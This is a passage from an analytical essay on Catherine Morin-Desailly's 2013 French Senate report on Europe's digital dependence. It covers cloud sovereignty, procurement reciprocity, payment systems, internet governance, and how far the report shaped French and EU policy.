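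European banks had tried to build an alternative called Monnet, but all 24 withdrew in April 2012 because they weren't sure they could keep interchange fees, which banks charge each other on card payments. The Commission wanted to abolish these fees, but in 2015 the EU capped them instead.

She noted that Russia seemed to be working on its own card payment system. It completed one after Visa and Mastercard cut off several Russian banks in 2014. When both companies left the country in 2022, Visa and Mastercard cards issued in Russia kept working there but not abroad. In a smaller case, Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, told *Le Monde* that the sanctions the United States imposed on him in August 2025 had cut him off from American payment cards, even in Europe.

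The European Central Bank estimated that international card companies handled 61% of card payments in the euro area in 2022. A group of European banks planned a rival card in 2020, dropped the plan, and in 2024 launched Wero, a phone service that moves money directly between bank accounts. In February 2026 the group agreed to link Wero with similar services in southern Europe and the Nordic countries. The central bank said in October 2025 that it could issue a digital euro in 2029 if the EU passed the necessary law in 2026.

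### Opening other countries' public contracts

Morin-Desailly reported that the EU opened 95% of its public contracts to foreign bidders, against 32% in the United States, 28% in Japan and none in China. These figures don't measure how many contracts foreign bidders win. In proposal 20, she backed a 2012 Commission plan to shut out bidders from countries that did not open their own markets.

The EU adopted the plan only in 2022, as the International Procurement Instrument. The Commission must first investigate and try to negotiate, and can then lower the scores of a country's bidders or exclude them. It first used this power in June 2025, when it barred Chinese companies from large contracts for medical devices. China responded within weeks by restricting European companies. The instrument has little effect on American cloud companies, because the United States belongs to the World Trade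 Organization's procurement agreement.

### Numergy, Cloudwatt and the European cloud

Under Proposal 21, public bodies would buy services from young European digital companies before those services reached the market. François Bourdoncle, who co-founded the French search engine Exalead, told Morin-Desailly that public contracts would give start-ups references to show other customers. She thought the same method could help create a European cloud.

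The French state had already put €150 million into a cloud project, but it split in two when Dassault Systèmes pulled out. The telecoms operator SFR and the computer maker Bull formed Numergy, while Orange and the defence group Thales formed Cloudwatt. The state took a third of each company, and each had about €225 million in capital. Morin-Desailly regretted that a single country had divided its effort. Neither company became a European cloud. SFR absorbed Numergy in 2016, and Orange closed Cloudwatt in 2020.

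European providers' share of the EU cloud market later fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, according to the European Commission, and has not recovered. Three foreign companies hold over 70%. Newman (2025) reported in *EU Cloud and AI Development Act to tackle EU's 'sad story'* that a senior Commission official used the phrase "sad story" to describe Europe's attempts to develop very large cloud companies. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, the Commission now wants European providers to reach 30% by 2035, roughly their share in 2017.

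The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published on 3 June 2026, would use public purchasing to get there. Member states would have to assess the sovereignty risks of cloud services for critical public services, as Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* explained. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out four levels of assurance:

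1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The provider can demonstrate its independence from non-EU countries.
3. The provider also meets criteria on EU ownership, control and staff.
4. The whole supply chain is transparent and free of foreign interference.

Level 1 keeps Montebourg's demand, and Morin-Desailly's objection to that demand explains why the Commission needed the other three levels. The most critical level includes defence. This resembles her proposal 9, which would have treated purchases of strategic digital equipment as security purchases, for which EU rules already let governments reject non-EU bidders.

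Parliament and the member states must both agree to the act before it becomes law. Members of the European Parliament said in November that the act should give Europe greater control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

### Is European preference worth the cost?

Some member states resisted the 2012 reciprocity plan because they expected to pay more for what they bought. Such measures also risk retaliation, as China's response on medical devices showed. European products may also be worse than foreign ones. When France chose Microsoft to host its national health research database in 2019, the government argued that no French company could meet all its needs.

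CCIA Europe (2026), a lobby group for technology companies, including large American ones, calls the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act discriminatory. It argues that each of the 27 governments would apply its own idea of sovereignty without improving security, and that private companies might have to switch to less competitive suppliers. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that most of the critics come from outside the EU.

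GLOBSEC, a security think tank, replies that the Commission is not trying to exclude American companies, since their access would depend on how sensitive the work is. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Zuzanna Warso (2026) worry instead that the act will probably preserve the status quo. Irion, who works at the Amsterdam institute that Morin-Desailly cited, objects that the Commission treats dependence as an information security problem. The act also uses a test of "public order", probably because world trade rules allow governments to discriminate on that ground.

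Morin-Desailly replied that security should outweigh price, and that the United States already did what she was proposing. Eleven American federal departments reserved 2.5% of their research funds for small companies. They paid several companies to test an idea, then financed prototypes from the best.

The security argument is stronger than the industrial one. If a government needs to keep certain records out of reach of American courts, a cheaper or better American service does not meet that need. The industrial argument works only if the favoured companies can eventually compete without help. The American programme makes small companies compete at each stage, whereas France put its money into ventures led by large established groups and got very little for it.

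### Start-ups, e-books and films

Proposals 22 to 30 concern innovation and culture. Of these, proposal 23, which called for more venture capital and easier stock market listings, probably matters most to Morin-Desailly's argument. Since 1998, the United States had produced a venture-funded digital company worth over $1 billion every three months on average. In Europe, Alternext, a stock market for smaller companies, had a total value of €5 billion, against €4,400 billion for Nasdaq. Promising European companies therefore sold themselves to foreign buyers.

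Morin-Desailly wrongly cited Facebook's purchase of Spotify in 2011 as an example; no such purchase took place. Spotify stayed independent, but its 2018 listing in New York still illustrates the weakness of European stock markets. The EU created a common regime for venture capital funds in April 2013, but this did not create a European equivalent of Nasdaq.

She had more success on culture. In Proposal 27, she called for VAT rates on e-books and online newspapers to be as low as those on printed ones. The Court of Justice ruled against France's reduced rate for e-books in 2015, but the member states changed the law in 2018 to allow such rates.

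Proposal 28 defended national subsidies for cinema. A country that subsidised a film could require the producer to spend up to 80% of the budget there, but the Commission wanted to limit this to the amount of the subsidy. For a €10 million film with €3 million in aid, the limit would have fallen from €8 million to €3 million. The final rules of November 2013 let a country require spending of up to 160% of the aid, or €4.8 million in this example, still capped at 80% of the budget.

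### Who speaks for Europe on digital matters?

In the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws, telecoms ministers dealt with networks, finance ministers with tax and justice ministers with data protection. In proposal 1, Morin-Desailly called for a separate digital formation of the Council to bring these ministers together. Robert Madelin of the Commission also considered the lack of one a problem, but the member states never created one.

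The EU also did not create the general advisory council in proposal 2, which would have brought together entrepreneurs, researchers, lawyers and philosophers. The video site Dailymotion had complained to Morin-Desailly that the Commission invited its foreign competitors to industry meetings, and she hoped a council would give Europeans some team spirit. The Commission has instead set up expert groups on narrower subjects.

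Proposal 10 was to strengthen the EU's presence in internet governance. At a UN telecoms conference in Dubai in 2012, governments had split over how much control states should have. Morin-Desailly wanted the EU to find a middle way between an internet largely under American supervision and the state control that China and Russia favoured. Companies, engineers and civil society would keep their say, and governments would get more recognition. The United States gave up its formal supervision of the internet's address system in 2016, and in December 2025 the UN made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, where all these groups meet. Both changes fit her position, but many other governments wanted them too, so they are weak evidence of greater European influence.

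Proposal 11 asked the EU to defend its industry in the world bodies that write technical standards. The Commission had recently investigated whether five European telecoms operators were shutting out competitors by working on mobile standards together. It closed the case in March 2013, after they moved the work to more open industry associations. By 2022 the Commission was more worried about foreign influence. The EU changed its rules that year so that national standards bodies, rather than companies, take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests from European organisations. The change protects Europe's own standards but does not give the EU more votes in the world bodies.

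## How was the report received in France, and did it influence EU policy?

Senators from several parties welcomed the report, and Morin-Desailly reused much of it in a second report and a resolution proposal. It is much harder to show that EU officials acted on it. Most of the ideas the EU later adopted had other advocates, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance changed the debate the most.

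### First reactions

Six other senators spoke when the European affairs committee discussed the report on 20 March 2013, and none disputed that Europe was becoming a digital colony. Simon Sutour, the Socialist chairman, expected the report to become a reference for debates on future EU laws. Jean Bizet, from the centre-right UMP, wanted a European digital tax that would go directly into the EU budget. He thought the member states would not harmonise their existing taxes until after he and his colleagues had left the Senate.

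Bizet complained that Europeans innovate while others get the business, citing the Minitel, the French network of home terminals that came before the web. André Gattolin, a Green, countered that the Minitel was so centralised and dependent on the state that it led France into a dead end. This is a reasonable warning about state-led digital industry, although Gattolin didn't apply it to any of the 30 proposals.

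The sharpest disagreement was over broadband. Gattolin objected to spending public money on networks that would mainly benefit Google, which paid no tax. He was using Morin-Desailly's own criticism of the Digital Agenda against her. He said that the French islands of Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon had put €12 million into networks and nothing into the hospital or the school. Sutour replied that businesses were leaving villages without broadband, and asked who would pay if the state did not. Gattolin answered, "The operators!" Morin-Desailly sided with Sutour, but wanted public and private money to share the cost.

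Joël Guerriau, a centrist, described a young singer from his town who had appeared on the television show *The Voice*. Someone else had posted her video on Yahoo and earned money from more than two million views. His question was about who gets paid, but Morin-Desailly only referred him to her pages on cybercrime.

Catherine Tasca, a former culture minister, defended the French term "cultural exception". She said it meant only that cultural goods should not be left to pure commerce, not that French culture was exceptional. Morin-Desailly promised to take this into account, but preferred "cultural diversity" because other countries understood it better.

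The committee received the report warmly, but nobody brought up essential facilities or European preference in public purchasing, so its reaction is weak evidence of what senators thought of the more contentious proposals.

It is unclear how much notice newspapers, internet companies and digital-rights groups took of the report in 2013. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), which advises the French government and parliament, invited Morin-Desailly to speak about internet governance. But CESE's *Audition de Mme Catherine Morin-Desailly, Sénatrice* (2013) introduces her as head of the Senate's study group on media and new technologies and does not mention the report, so the council may have invited her as the Senate's specialist rather than because of the report.

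### Snowden and the September speech

In June 2013, eleven weeks after the committee met, newspapers began to publish documents that Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency. Some described PRISM, a programme through which the agency obtained users' data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other American companies. Morin-Desailly had warned about the surveillance that American law allowed, and the documents were evidence that the agencies were carrying it out.

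On 18 September Morin-Desailly gave the closing speech at a national symposium on cyberdefence research. In *La colonisation numérique de l'Europe* (2013), she called PRISM only "half a surprise", because her report had already dealt at length with Europeans' loss of control over their data. Her claim to foresight is partly justified. She had described the 2008 change in American law on which PRISM relied, but had not predicted the programme.

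In proposal 8 of her report, on certifying routers, Morin-Desailly named China as an example of a country that might use cheap equipment for espionage. When she repeated the proposal in September, she referred only to "supplier countries".

Morin-Desailly admitted that the report's title was a little provocative, but answered its question by saying that the digital colonisation of Europe was under way. She called on European and national leaders to work for Europe's "digital decolonisation". She mostly repeated the March proposals, but this time she also urged the EU not to give up on its own payment system. She was worried by suspicions that the United States was breaking an agreement meant to protect Europeans' bank data.

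### The government and the National Assembly

EU leaders were due to discuss the digital economy at a summit on 24 and 25 October. In a paper dated 16 September, the French government told them that Europe must not become merely a consumer of digital services developed elsewhere. It asked the Commission to propose a law on the main platforms by mid-2014, with rules on access, transparency and non-discrimination. It also wanted lower VAT on some online cultural goods, and it wanted companies to pay tax where they made their profits.

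All this was close to Morin-Desailly's position, but the government did not mention her. Nor did Fleur Pellerin, the minister for the digital economy, when she spoke to the National Assembly's European affairs committee on 2 October. Pellerin said the EU's dispute with Microsoft had lasted ten years, long enough for a complainant to disappear. She wanted a European authority to settle disputes with platforms in less than a year, and she wanted platforms to be subject to rules set in advance, as telecoms operators were. Morin-Desailly had made much the same case in proposals 4 and 5.

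In *La stratégie numérique de l'Union européenne* (2013), Hervé Gaymard of the UMP and Axelle Lemaire, a Socialist, printed the government's paper and Pellerin's evidence alongside their own report for the Assembly. They did not cite Morin-Desailly either, although they cited Colin and Collin's report on digital taxation.

Gaymard and Lemaire agreed with Morin-Desailly that the EU had no clear doctrine, that its departments worked separately, and that it kept regulating telecoms operators while the giant platforms escaped regulation. Telecoms made up barely 9% of Europe's digital economy. American companies accounted for 80% of the digital sector's stock market value and European companies for 3%. Like Morin-Desailly, Gaymard and Lemaire treated these problems as a question of sovereignty, and Lemaire quoted the same estimate of what Europeans' personal data were worth.

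Their proposals were milder. Their draft resolution called for fair rules for platforms, coordinated taxation, more venture capital and easier access to public contracts for small innovative companies. It did not include a European preference, certification of routers or a ban on sending data to foreign authorities. In *La stratégie numérique de l'Union européenne*, a follow-up report for the Assembly's economic affairs committee, Erhel (2013) pointed out that they had not discussed the EU's planned data protection regulation, which was central to Morin-Desailly's argument.

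Morin-Desailly had accused the government of thinking in purely French terms, whereas Gaymard and Lemaire endorsed the government's paper in full. Lemaire was also less pessimistic than Morin-Desailly's report, which feared underdevelopment. She accepted that Europe was in decline in this sector but did not want people to forget its strengths, such as its well-educated workforce.

Gaymard and Lemaire listed only five people they had heard, all from two government offices. One of the five, Matthieu Autret, was also on Morin-Desailly's list. He worked for the office that coordinates French positions on EU matters, so he could have passed on her ideas. But it is just as likely that both reports reflected what officials like him already thought.

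### The 2014 report

Late in 2013, the Senate set up a mission on internet governance at the request of Morin-Desailly's centrist group. It had 33 members, with the Socialist Gaëtan Gorce as chairman and Morin-Desailly as rapporteur. The mission's full report, *Nouveau rôle et nouvelle stratégie pour l'Union européenne dans la gouvernance mondiale* (Morin-Desailly, 2014), lists six vice-presidents besides her. Four of them, including Bizet and Gattolin, had been on the European affairs committee when it discussed her first report.

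In *L'Europe au secours de l'Internet*, the report's official summary, Morin-Desailly (2014) again called Europe a "colony of the digital world", this time without a question mark. To support the claim, she now noted that Europe had eight of the world's 100 largest high-tech groups, down from twelve two years earlier.

Morin-Desailly later repeated many of her 2013 proposals, including a digital formation of the Council, stricter competition rules for platforms, new European taxation, and equal VAT on digital and physical cultural goods. She now asked France and Germany to launch the European cloud and a European operating system for mobile phones.

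The new material was mostly about governance. Morin-Desailly had already called for a stronger EU presence in the bodies that run the internet. She now also wanted to rebuild one of them, ICANN, the Californian organisation that manages internet addresses. ICANN would come under international or, preferably, Swiss law, like the International Committee of the Red Cross, and answer to a new World Internet Council. A treaty would set out the principles, and internet users might ratify it online.

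In her 2014 report, she also called for closer supervision of France's own intelligence services, a subject missing from the 30 proposals in the 2013 report. This made her criticism of American surveillance more consistent. The free-software association April responded to the 2014 report, so its reaction doesn't show how people received the 2013 one.

### The two resolutions

Morin-Desailly's work led to two proposals for European resolutions, which the government could cite in EU negotiations. The first, on reforming internet governance, became a Senate resolution on 24 November 2014. It covered the same subject as proposal 10 of the 2013 report, but came directly from the mission's report.

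The second, *Pour une stratégie européenne du numérique globale, offensive et ambitieuse*, was more ambitious. Morin-Desailly and Gorce (2015) tabled it on 4 May, two days before the Commission published a new digital strategy. They also based it on the 2014 report, but its main demands date from 2013, and two of them had improved.

On platform regulation, Morin-Desailly and Gorce dropped the essential-facility test and asked for special rules for platforms that "structure" the economy, to rebalance relations between those platforms and the businesses that used them. The new proposal was vaguer, but closer to the approach the EU eventually took in the Digital Markets Act.

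Morin-Desailly's 2013 report left open what a European digital tax should apply to. The 2015 proposal suggested taxing advertising revenue or the collection of personal data, at a low rate and with an exemption for small companies. Under the proposal, a smaller group of countries would, if necessary, introduce the tax without waiting for the OECD.

Gattolin handled the proposal for the European affairs committee, which supported it and added a stronger call for industrial policy and fair competition in trade talks. Sido (2015), in *Pour une stratégie européenne du numérique globale, offensive et ambitieuse*, then reported on it for the economic affairs committee. That committee said it largely supported the proposal, and it adopted about ten amendments to make the text more precise and add to it. Its immediate aim was to strengthen France's position at an EU summit on 25 and 26 June.

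By the time of Bruno Sido's report, the link to the 2013 report had become indirect. Sido presented the proposal as a follow-up to the 2014 report and took his criticism of the EU's telecoms plans from Gaymard and Lemaire.

### Did Brussels listen?

The 2013 report has documented links to Morin-Desailly's own later work and, through that work, to the Senate. There is no comparable evidence that the European Commission drew on it. Some Commission officials knew her views because she had interviewed them, but that does not mean they changed their own. In September 2013 Neelie Kroes, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, proposed another set of telecoms rules. Morin-Desailly complained in her speech that the rules still took only the consumer's side.

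The Senate's resolutions offered a better way to influence the EU, through the French government. But the government had already asked for rules on platforms in September 2013, more than a year before the first resolution, and the Commission did not propose the Digital Markets Act until December 2020.

Sido credited governments with changing the Commission's approach by 2015. In his account, France, Germany, Italy and Spain pressed the Commission to look beyond the single market, and its May 2015 strategy included some regulation and industrial policy as a result. Britain and the Netherlands were still urging caution on platforms. Sido was writing to support the French position, so he had a reason to think that French diplomacy had worked. Still, pressure from governments explains the change more directly than a two-year-old Senate report does.

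Many of the ideas were also older than the report. The virtual permanent establishment came from Colin and Collin, and Pellerin told the Assembly in October 2013 that an OECD working group had already put it in a draft convention. Jean-Michel Hubert's study of the digital industry dated from 2010, as did a report that Mario Monti, a former competition commissioner, wrote for the Commission's president. Monti's report discussed a digital single market, tax coordination and industrial policy.

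Snowden's disclosures and the courts influenced EU data policy more than the report did. The Commission had dropped a limit on sending data to foreign authorities. After the disclosures, the European Parliament restored a version of it, and in 2014 Morin-Desailly asked the EU to keep the Parliament's text. Max Schrems based his complaint against Safe Harbor on PRISM, a US surveillance program that Snowden had revealed.

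The proposals that had fewer other supporters are a fairer test of her influence. The EU did not adopt her proposals for a digital formation of the Council, a general advisory council, or political objectives for competition policy. The proposals that did become EU law, such as fair access to platforms and lower VAT on e-books, already had backing from governments, industries or the European Parliament, so the EU could well have adopted them without her report. The report may have helped French politicians from different parties agree on these demands, and the support from Gorce and Gattolin is some evidence of that.
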